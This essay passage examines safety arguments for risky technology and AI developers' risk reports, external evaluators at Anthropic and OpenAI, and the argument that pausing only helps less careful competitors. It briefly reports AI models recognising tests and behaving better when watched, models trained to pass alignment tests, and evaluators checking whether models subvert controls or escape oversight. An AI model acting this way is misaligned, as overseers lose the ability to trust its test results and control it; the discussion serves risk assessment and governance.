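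The 2008 review of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva was better designed. This time the reviewers considered whether the collider might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. They gave three arguments, each of which would still help if the one before it failed. Any black hole should evaporate almost at once. If it did not, it should keep its electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made charged black holes that did no damage. If black holes were both stable and neutral, any kind that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

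The LHC reviewers did not publish a probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, later gave one below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. No argument could justify so small a number, because the chance that the argument contains a mistake is far larger.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

Ord and colleagues express this problem as a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the safety argument is sound:

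P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The first term is the risk if the argument is sound, P(X|A), multiplied by the chance that it is sound. The second is the risk if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed. A safety report gives only P(X|A), because no argument can fully account for its own mistakes.

Suppose that a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. We think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe:

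P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Almost all of it comes from the second term, and the total can't be lower than that term. Even if a refined calculation lowered the report's figure to one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million. A second argument, equally reliable and fully independent of the first, would help far more. The chance that both were flawed would be one in a million, and the total risk would fall to about two in a billion.

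The chance that a safety analysis contains a flaw is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received the scrutiny that leading journals give, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) had about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

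Such errors can lie in the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin's theory was wrong when he estimated the Earth's age as far too low, because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The 1954 bomb test was a failure of the model. NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Checking the arithmetic of a safety argument would catch only errors of calculation.

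Uncertainty can often mean just as well that the true risk is lower than the report says, but a figure of one in a billion leaves almost no room for the true risk to be lower. Nobody can be certain that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world, but Ord and colleagues argue that the formula does not therefore forbid everything. With no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out.

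A more serious weakness is that somebody has to guess how likely a catastrophe is if the safety argument is flawed. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The probability of catastrophe given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume this without further argument, but a physicist who found the black-hole scenario absurd would have assumed it readily. The formula doesn't settle that disagreement, but both sides can use it to identify the number they need to argue about.

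The correction matters more for a company that says the risk is low than for one that admits to a 10% risk, because a small chance of error hardly changes a figure that large. Suppose a developer estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, but its argument has a 5% chance of being flawed, in which case the risk would be 2%. The total risk is then about 0.11%, roughly eleven times the developer's estimate.

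### Saunders's ranking of evidence

Saunders ranks the kinds of evidence that a company might offer, from best to worst:

1. A mathematical proof that the risks are impossible. Saunders thinks this cannot be done for AI, because nobody knows how to specify the risks mathematically.
2. A solid theory of the technology that allows precise estimates of the risk. Nuclear physics can provide one, but AI research probably cannot.
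3. A safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe enough, if scientists broadly accept it and tests support it.
4. Extensive tests that try to bring out dangerous abilities and fail.
5. Tests that do bring out danger, if the developer understands the cause well enough to prevent all similar problems.
6. Tests that bring out danger, if the developer has only patched the particular behaviour.
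7. An argument in which independent reviewers find significant holes.
8. An argument that no independent reviewer has examined.
9. "Vibes", the impressions of people who have used the system a little and seen nothing dangerous.

Saunders considers patching a problem unacceptable when the risk is catastrophic, because a developer that doesn't understand the problem cannot know how many similar ones remain.

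The ranking is useful, but it may give too much credit to tests that find no danger. Unlike a bomb, an AI model can sometimes tell that it is being tested and behave better than it would elsewhere. When that happens, a clean result in the fourth category could be worth less than a well-understood failure in the fifth.

### Where AI safety cases stand

Anthropic's risk reports are among the most detailed public attempts at a safety case for frontier models, and the latest runs to 186 pages. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025), judged the risk that the company's models' own actions would contribute to a catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic had its own staff and METR, the nonprofit evaluator, review it. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its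 developer did not intend, from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the latest edition.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes several claims about the risk from misalignment. Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can hide. The expected harm from known misalignment is low. Undetected severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. Even if some of these claims are wrong, safeguards would probably prevent or limit much of the harm. Like the LHC review, this argument has several layers, so one mistake would not necessarily undermine its conclusion.

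However, the layers are not fully independent. If models often recognise tests, Anthropic could be wrong about both their hidden abilities and their aims. It lists this among the limitations of its case, along with the possibility that abilities will change suddenly as models grow. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but that review should not count as independent.

The August report also contains an example of a failed assumption. Anthropic had to revise its earlier rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons after disclosing a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous use. The company had failed to notice the gap for eleven months. Any estimate from that period that assumed the classifiers were working was conditional on a false assumption.

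Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the misalignment argument for METR in October. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk as of July 2026 was low. But they based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than on Anthropic's training or safeguards preventing one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

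The misalignment argument therefore belongs seventh in Saunders's ranking, even though its conclusion may well be true. The stronger part of the case, the models' limited abilities, is evidence of the fourth kind and will stop holding as models improve. This is already happening with the risk that AI will speed up its own development by automating AI research. METR (2026) found in May that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

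In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, argues that the whole field is at an early stage, with no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but their training may have taught the models to do well on those tests. On this view, talk of "auditing" safety claims is premature, because companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify.

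### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that such testing could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, because they arose much earlier in development. The paper adds that many risks depend on the company as much as on the model. For example, they can depend on whether the company's monitoring covers every internal use, which an evaluator who sees only the model cannot check.

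In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators access like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. By mid-October six METR staff were working in Anthropic's offices. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that they had company equipment and could use internal tools. Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive information, but according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), it cannot veto their conclusions. These terms are better than those for the October review, which Anthropic could have blocked altogether, though it made no redactions.

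In September, Sam Altman also promised assessors access like an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will set its own priorities as it looks for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks more like contract work than outside assessment, but welcomes the programme as a whole because OpenAI started it voluntarily.

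The terms for the other two are fairly narrow. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert the controls on them. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts the team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may say publicly when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

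Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December, in which Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Transluce can use a handful of models and read their unedited reasoning, but says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused.

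Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, because an internal model did most of the damage in the Hugging Face attack. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That is better than giving them only to the staff under review, but the public will have to trust the committee to act on them.

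### Why the companies limit access and publication

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic gives two reasons for not publishing everything. Some information would help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of the company's computing power and training. Both reasons are legitimate. A full account of how a model could help make a weapon would be dangerous, and publishing a faster way to train models could make competitors' models more dangerous.

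But secrecy also makes conclusions harder to check, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know that something is missing. But they cannot judge whether the missing evidence supports the conclusions, and METR itself says that much of it has more than one plausible interpretation.

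Leaving out evidence can also make a company look safer than it is. When they wrote their October review, Jurkovic and colleagues had seen examples that Anthropic left out of its public report, and these led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public report would have been too optimistic, even if every sentence in it was true.

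OpenAI explained its limits differently, telling NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list. Its agreement with Transluce also lets it screen staff for security problems and conflicts of interest, which is reasonable for people who will handle an unreleased model. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, was not satisfied. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages, and Von Arx told NPR that employees are the people who "help you find your blind spots".

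In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled what embedded evaluators should see, how they should report or who should pay them. But this is a better excuse for a short pilot than for permanently restricting what evaluators may see. If nobody yet knows which evidence matters, evaluators need broad access, because a company that chooses in advance what to show them is likely to leave out whatever it has overlooked itself.

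### Whom the evidence should convince

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit. METR is also small, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has over it, whereas bank supervisors work for a government that can punish the bank.

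The criticism of METR's independence seems too sweeping, since METR has published conclusions that Anthropic is unlikely to have welcomed. Few people understand frontier models well enough to assess them, and most of them know one another. Financial ties deserve at least as much attention as these personal ones. Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate, yet it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building up evaluation over five years. Accenture is far too large to need Anthropic as a customer, but it also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has its own reasons to hope that the models turn out to be safe.

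Gyges is right about authority. An embedded evaluator can discover that a company's safety argument is weak, and can usually say so publicly, but it cannot stop a training run. If the developer is to bear the burden of proof, someone outside the company must be able to rule that it hasn't met that burden and pause the project. As long as the company makes that ruling itself, the burden in practice falls on the evaluators, who must find something alarming enough to change the company's mind.

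A regulator with the power to refuse permission is therefore the natural audience for the full evidence. It could read the passages that Anthropic redacted without passing them to competitors, much as nuclear inspectors read confidential plans, though it would probably need METR's help to understand them. The public should still see as much as possible, both because it bears the risk and because, as Cotra argues, nobody can develop safety standards while everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. Open publication can also expose errors. Because the collider argument was published, two researchers could check it, and they found a flaw that Brookhaven's reviewers had missed.

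## The argument that stopping would only help a worse competitor

A developer that cannot show its next model to be safe enough still has one defence left, which is that somebody else would build the same thing and take less care over it. In full, the argument runs:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI, whatever we do.
2. We are more careful than the rivals who would take our place.
3. If we stopped, the total risk to the public would therefore rise, or at least not fall.
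4. A company may do whatever leaves the public in less danger, and perhaps it must.
5. So we may continue, and perhaps we must.

Britain's nuclear limits apply to absolute risk, which here means the total chance of catastrophe from a system or an industry. A company that says stopping would only help a worse competitor is appealing instead to marginal risk, the difference its own conduct makes compared with some baseline, such as what its competitors would do anyway. It could belong to an industry with a 10% chance of killing everyone and still claim, perhaps truthfully, to be making people safer.

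### Anthropic's version

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, contains the most carefully developed version of this argument. Anthropic added the argument in version 3.0, in February 2026. As of early December, it listed version 3.4, in force since July, as current.

Before 2026, Anthropic pledged to keep the absolute risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other developers did, and to pause if it could not. It has since dropped that pledge, which always had an exception. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the exception originally covered only an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor heading recklessly towards a global catastrophe. The second version widened it to any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. So Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards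 that it could loosen if rivals did not match them, but it now starts from weaker ones and promises to tighten them if rivals tighten theirs or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

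The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, a model might be able to replace the few world-leading specialists a team would otherwise need to design a new biological weapon. Anthropic promises to extend its existing safeguards to cover more of the ways such a team might use the model. For the industry, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-funded groups could not misuse or steal the model, which would probably require security at about level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND. In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) noted that RAND considers level 5, the standard for stopping the most capable states, "currently not possible".

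Anthropic also makes some commitments that depend on what its competitors do. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
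| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

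These terms may soon matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expects to build. Anthropic did not think its newest released model had crossed the threshold.

None of Anthropic's commitments requires a delay in a close race against a careless rival, or when it cannot tell how careful its rivals are. In those cases it says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. The omission is consistent with the argument that stopping does harm in a close race against a careless rival, but the public also has the most reason to want a firm promise in that situation.

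Anthropic must meet extra requirements if it relies on marginal risk, meaning that it finds the absolute risk from the industry is high and justifies going ahead partly by comparison with other developers. Its risk report must then compare its models and safeguards with theirs, explain how the comparison affected its conclusion, and describe both the benefits of continuing and what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission, as well as from the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy.

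These steps are valuable because they would make Anthropic state the argument openly and defend it to more people. But they apply only if Anthropic itself concludes that the industry's risk is high, which gives its executives a reason to conclude that the risk is low.

### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, supports the change and thinks the old pledge was a mistake, partly because of its effect on honesty. Staff knew that declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold might force the company to stop for years, since nobody knew how to achieve the required security quickly. Karnofsky does not think their judgements were unreasonable, but felt strong pressure to find that the models fell short of the threshold.

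Karnofsky also doubts that a lone pause would be an effective warning. A developer may go through a long period when it can no longer show that its models are safe but cannot show that they are dangerous either. Anthropic describes its evidence on biological weapons in much the same way. A company that stopped during this period might look deluded, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire. It would also lose influence, because the company in the lead is the most credible one to propose ending the race. Karnofsky accepts that stopping alone could be right in some future situations, but does not trust anyone to specify them well enough in advance to make a binding promise.

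The point about honesty is strong. Williams and Freund, who work at the research organisation GovAI, at first disliked the new policy but came to prefer it to a pledge that Anthropic would probably not have honoured. They think that if the company had left the pledge in place and relied on the exception, it would have had a reason to call its marginal risk small even when it was not.

Karnofsky's claim about the alarm is harder to judge, because no leading developer has tried a long pause. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal, and that a report admitting to an unacceptable risk while justifying the release anyway won't provoke the same reaction. They seem right, because giving something up is stronger evidence of what a company believes than publishing a report.

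### George the chemist

Philosophers discussed this kind of excuse long before anyone applied it to AI. In 1973 Bernard Williams described George, a chemist with small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that works on chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague replies that the work will go on regardless, and that if George refuses, the post will go to a man with no scruples who will pursue the research with more zeal.

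If consequences are all that matter, George should obviously take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive later. Bernard Williams thought it a fault in a moral theory if it made the question so easy. He held that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, and that George loses his integrity if he must drop his deepest commitments whenever other people's conduct makes that useful.

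The comparison helps AI companies less than it may seem to. George would make the world safer by doing the job slowly, while a frontier developer tries to do it faster and better than anybody else. But integrity gives a company a weaker reason to refuse than it gives George. If a developer's withdrawal really did put everyone in more danger, it would be strange for the company to put its integrity before other people's lives. George's case does support a right to refuse. Even if a company may continue, it does not follow that its owners must, or that an engineer who resigns has done wrong.

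A different tradition asks when causing a lesser evil is justified. Firefighters may burn down a house to make a firebreak that will save a town, but people usually accept this justification only if there is no less harmful way, the evil avoided is much greater, and the town compensates the owner. In one respect a careful developer has an easier case than the firefighters, because it need not sacrifice anybody for the sake of others. If its presence lowers everyone's chance of death, then on the ex ante view, which considers each person's prospects beforehand, nobody has a good objection to it. But unlike firefighters who did not start the fire, each AI developer contributes to the danger that the others give as their reason for continuing.

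### Making no difference

In 1975, Jonathan Glover imagined a hundred bandits who each eat one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed no one, but the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a share of the harm, even if that share is too small to notice.

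Derek Parfit went further in 1984, arguing that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if that act alone makes nothing worse. Suppose two people shoot the same victim at the same moment, and either bullet would have been fatal. Each can truly say that the victim would have died anyway, but on Parfit's view both acted wrongly because together they killed the victim.

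AI developers may be in a similar position. Suppose three of them together create a 10% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. If any one stops, the other two hire its staff, win its customers and reach the same point a little later, so the risk falls only to 9.5%. If all three stop, the risk falls to 1%.

Each developer can correctly say that it adds half a percentage point of risk. These contributions add up to 1.5 points, yet together the developers add nine. Suppose that they stop one after another and that the risk is 8% when only one is left. The first to stop lowers the risk by 0.5 points, the second by 1.5 and the last by 7. Each developer has measured its contribution as if it would be the first to stop, when stopping lowers the risk least. The Shapley value, a fairer method from economics, averages each developer's contribution over every order in which they could stop. Since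 the three are alike, this makes each responsible for three points.

Even half a percentage point of marginal risk amounts to 40 million expected deaths if 8 billion people are at risk. It is also 50 times the British upper limit for one person's annual risk from a nuclear site. A developer that proves its marginal risk is a small part of the total has therefore not proved that the risk is small.

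### Offering to stop together

In this example, it would be far better for all three developers to stop than for one to stop alone. Each should therefore offer to stop if the other two do. A developer loses little by making this offer if the others refuse, and if they accept, the risk falls from 10% to 1%. A developer that turns down such an offer can no longer use competition as an excuse for continuing, because it has helped to keep the competition going.

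Anthropic has committed to match careful competitors only when it has strong evidence that they can already make a strong safety case. If all three developers made that commitment, each could wait for the others indefinitely without breaking it. It would be better for each to promise to stop on a fixed date, provided that the other two sign the same promise and let inspectors check that they keep it.

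Karnofsky would probably reply that the race is not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party gains by continuing whatever the others do, but all would prefer a joint stop to a joint race. Karnofsky thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause simply as an opportunity. If they do not want a joint stop, an offer of one will not attract them.

That may well be true of some companies, but making the offer would reveal which ones. It would also strengthen the case for a law, since a law can bind a company that prefers to race. Williams and Freund similarly argue that if the core problem is collective action, Anthropic should, by its own logic, push harder for regulation than they thought it was doing in early 2026.

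### When a careful developer's exit raises the risk

The example becomes more favourable to the argument if the developers differ. Call them A, B and C, and suppose A is by far the most careful. If A leaves, its researchers and customers go to B and C, nobody is left to set an example, and the risk rises from 10% to 11%. If all three stop, the risk is still 1%.

A's presence now saves 80 million lives in expectation. If A can only stay or leave, it should stay. Anyone who thinks A should leave on principle has to justify that to the people whose risk would rise.

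A would need to be fairly sure of its figures, though. Suppose its exit has a 60% chance of raising the risk by one point and a 40% chance of calming the race and lowering the risk by two points. Its exit would then lower the risk by 0.2 points on average, even though A is probably right that leaving would do harm.

A real company can also stay but go more slowly, or keep a dangerous model from its customers. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced a delay of about six weeks for its next frontier model. Accounts differ on what it delayed. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, and Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describe a delay to the release. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes a delay to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic could extend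 the delay if its safety work is behind in January.

Anthropic also promised not to use a new frontier model for research on improving AI during the first 14 days after training it. Parekh, citing a Reuters report, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The difference gives a rough idea of how much caution Anthropic thinks it can exercise alone without losing too much ground to competitors. Voluntarily doing part of what it wants the law to require of everyone is a reasonable response to competition.

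The voluntary part may not be large enough. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when he ought to stop. If six more generations of models follow once AI begins to improve itself, as Häggström supposes, waits of 14 days each would add up to only 12 weeks. The example of the three developers gives some support to both sides, because slowing slightly may be the best that A can do alone but leaves nearly all of the 10% in place.

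### Whether joining the race speeds it up

So far, the pace of B and C has been treated as fixed in the example unless A leaves, but competitors react to one another. Amodei accepts this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). His strategy is a "race to the top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and its rivals copy them. He writes that this works better for the leading company, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

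There is evidence that good practices spread. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one in 2023. Amodei also describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies usually take more interest in the practice after a few such messages.

If rivals watch Anthropic this closely, however, they almost certainly notice how fast it is moving. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic leads others to race to build superintelligence by doing so itself, and that its safety practices are worth copying but far from adequate. He adds that a company can set a good example from second place. This happened in 2023, when OpenAI copied the idea of a safety framework from Anthropic even though OpenAI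 had the most capable model. Weaker standards can spread in the same way. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use version 3.0 as an excuse to loosen their own policies without adding anything in return.

Karnofsky's point that rivals would gain staff and investment from a pause is a real counterargument. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, and the answer probably depends on the company's position. If the leader stops, rivals lose a target to chase and techniques they might have copied, whereas a company in fourth place that stops mostly frees up its staff and computers for others to use.

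### The choice of baseline

The effect on rivals also changes what a company should compare itself with. Suppose that B and C would have moved more slowly if A had never existed, and that the risk today would then be 6%. A's effect depends entirely on the comparison:

| Compared with a world in which | Risk in that world | A's effect on today's 10% |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves now | 11% | Lowers the risk by one point |
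| A never existed | 6% | Raises the risk by four points |
| All three stop | 1% | Takes part in raising the risk by nine points |

All three rows can be true at once. The first is the right one for A to use when deciding whether to leave tomorrow, because A cannot change the past. But that row does not show that A's record is good. If founding the company raised the risk to 10%, then A helped create the danger that now makes its exit harmful, and it owes the public more than a bystander would.

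Amodei uses the more demanding comparison, at least in principle, when he says the aim was to make the overall risk lower than "if we didn't exist". Anthropic's policy uses a more lenient one, defining marginal risk analysis as arguing that the company's risks are relatively lower, given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems".

Using the word "unavoidably" assumes much of what is in dispute. A and B each count the other's risk as unavoidable. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies find profitable. The largest developers influence that regulation, so they have some control over the risks they treat as given.

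Other industries mostly avoid the problem. Ziosi and colleagues describe the usual procedure in safety work, in which a company compares a risk with criteria set beforehand, reduces it until it is acceptable, and does not release the product if it can't. In aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic accidents for everyone. An airline with a defective aircraft can't argue that its passengers would otherwise fly with a worse airline, because the regulator can ground both. The closest thing to marginal reasoning that Ziosi and colleagues mention is a principle called "globally at least equivalent", which can permit a new risk if the operator has achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. That principle requires an actual reduction, whereas a developer that argues from competition offsets its own risk against harm it only predicts a competitor would cause.

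### Why every developer thinks it is the careful one

Several companies can each believe that they are the most careful, but at most one of them can be right. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they did not want Google to control advanced AI. Some of its staff left, largely over safety, and founded Anthropic in 2021. Whatever the merits of each decision, both times people who distrusted the existing developers started another competitor.

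Staff who believe in their company's mission are poor judges of whether it is safer than its rivals. They see their colleagues' good intentions but only their rivals' published results. They may also have a lot of money at stake. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it sold shares to the public on November 19. The day before, the Center for AI Safety had published a statement about the severe risks from the company's work. The statement has more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates. The signatures show that many well-informed outsiders are unwilling to take Anthropic's care for granted, though they don't prove that it is more reckless than its rivals.

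Anthropic also admits that it often lacks the information to judge its rivals. It cites this as a reason for limiting its conditional commitments, and Karnofsky says that it is very hard to know how well competitors control their risks. But a company also needs that information to claim that stopping would leave the world less safe. Anthropic's two positions can be consistent, because it might know that one rival is careless without knowing about the rest. Still, a company should hold claims about its rivals to the same standard of evidence whether they favour continuing or caution. An outside body with access to all the leading developers could compare them much better than any one of them can.

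### Saunders's conditions for racing

Saunders defines a race precisely. Suppose Alice is considering an action that would harm other people. She thinks it is justified because it would improve her chance of beating Bob, the world would be better off if she won, and that benefit outweighs the harm. Alice is then racing, even if her action does not make Bob go any faster. By this definition, anyone at a leading Western laboratory who would prefer the whole field to go more slowly is working for a company in a race.

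Saunders does not rule out racing. He would have understood joining the Manhattan Project in case Hitler built an atomic bomb. But he does not trust people to decide each step by its expected consequences, because their information may be wrong or their judgement corrupt. He looks instead for rules that would be good for anyone in a similar position to follow, including people who are mistaken about their position. He arrives at four such rules for races.

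A company should have an exit plan with written conditions under which it would stop racing, such as a lead so large that it doesn't need more speed, or a change in either side that makes winning less important. Saunders thinks it unrealistic for a laboratory to send everyone home. It could instead stop making its models more capable and work on products and on making existing models more reliable. Anthropic's commitment to delay if it is clearly ahead is a partial exit plan.

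The company also needs accurate and current intelligence on its rivals, or it may end up racing when no rival is close. The Manhattan Project is again an example. Germany was not close to a bomb, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned when that became clear, but nearly everyone else stayed. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to take the idea of a bomb seriously, later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing." Saunders adds that a rival may be close behind only because it copies the leader, and may be unable to overtake it. Anyone who wants to race China should rely on people who track the construction of Chinese data centres, rather than on a general fear of what China might do.

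Next, the company should compare the danger of the rival winning with the danger that racing adds. Suppose that at a moderate pace the company has a 40% chance of winning, and that the chance of catastrophe is 5% if it wins and 10% if the rival does. The total risk is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 10% = 8%. Racing raises the company's chance of winning to 70%, but both sides now take fewer precautions, so the chance of catastrophe rises to 8% if the company wins and 14% if the rival does. The total risk is then 0.7 × 8% + 0.3 × 14% = 9.8%. Racing has increased the total risk, even though the company's victory would still be safer than the rival's.

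The comparison also depends on which catastrophe we fear. If the danger is a dictatorship that uses AI to dominate other countries, it matters a great deal who wins. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which also called for a slower pace, argues that not building AI could hand it to authoritarian powers. But if the danger is AI that nobody can control, the winner's politics matter only if they affect how carefully it builds. Saunders fears an authoritarian state with dangerous technology, but is more afraid that both sides will escalate and neglect safety.

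Finally, Saunders wants serious attempts at alternatives to racing. Negotiation takes few resources by comparison, and it cannot succeed if nobody tries it. A country could attract its rival's best researchers, or companies could compete on reliability instead of raw ability. Saunders even considers sabotage, like the wartime raids on heavy-water production in Norway, but only by governments against a reckless party. Saunders would not condone it today.

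Saunders recalls seeing no serious effort at OpenAI to follow these rules, apart from one alternative to racing that came to nothing and a clause about assisting another project instead of competing with it, which seemed mostly unrealistic. The rules are demanding, but a company that sincerely regretted the race would want to follow most of them. Their weakest point is that Saunders leaves the company to judge its own compliance, and a written exit condition does little if the people who decide whether the company has met it also profit from the race.

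### When the argument succeeds

The argument can succeed only if current evidence, checked by outsiders, shows that a company's rivals are likely to reach the same capabilities at nearly the same time without copying its work. Showing that somebody will build the technology eventually is not enough, because even a few years' delay could be valuable for safety research and legislation.

Outsiders must also judge the company to be more careful than the rivals who would replace it, by a margin larger than the likely error in the comparison. The company must account for its effect on the pace of the whole field and compare continuing with every realistic alternative, including going more slowly. If slowing by six months would lower the total risk, the harm from quitting altogether does not justify refusing to slow down.

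The company must be trying to end the situation it gives as its excuse. It should publicly offer to stop or slow down if its competitors do, accept inspection, and support laws that would bind it as well as them. It should also publish the absolute risk alongside the marginal risk, so that people know how much danger they face, and say what evidence would make it stop. Amodei, for example, says that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. This condition is stricter than the argument from competition requires, since that argument could justify continuing in an industry that was sure to remain dangerous, as long as a careful developer lowered the total risk slightly.

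If a company meets all these conditions, it may take part in the race, but only at the slowest pace that still keeps the total risk down. In the example, A would then be right to stay in the race. The public would still face a 10% chance of catastrophe, and governments would have strong reason to stop A along with B and C.

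## Paying for harm and answering for it

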